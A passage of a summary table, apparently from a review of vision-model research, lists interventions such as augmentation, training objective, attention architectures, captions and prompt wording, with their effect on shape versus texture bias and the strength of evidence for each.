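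| Augmentation | Towards shape, from 19.5% to 62.2% | Strong | Visual cues |
| Breaking the link between texture and label | Towards the object, until the link returns | Strong at first, weak for a lasting effect | Visual cues |
| Training objective | Small once augmentation is the same | Moderate | Visual cues |
| Attention instead of convolution | Little or none | Moderate for local attention, weak for full transformers | Visual cues |
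| Captions | Unclear | Weak, because the pictures differ too | Mostly visual cues |
| Wording of the prompt | Either way | Moderate, but the wording may change the task | Visual cues |
| Human similarity judgements | Towards category, with better accuracy under shift | Moderate; the teacher may explain part of the gain | Partly label against looks |
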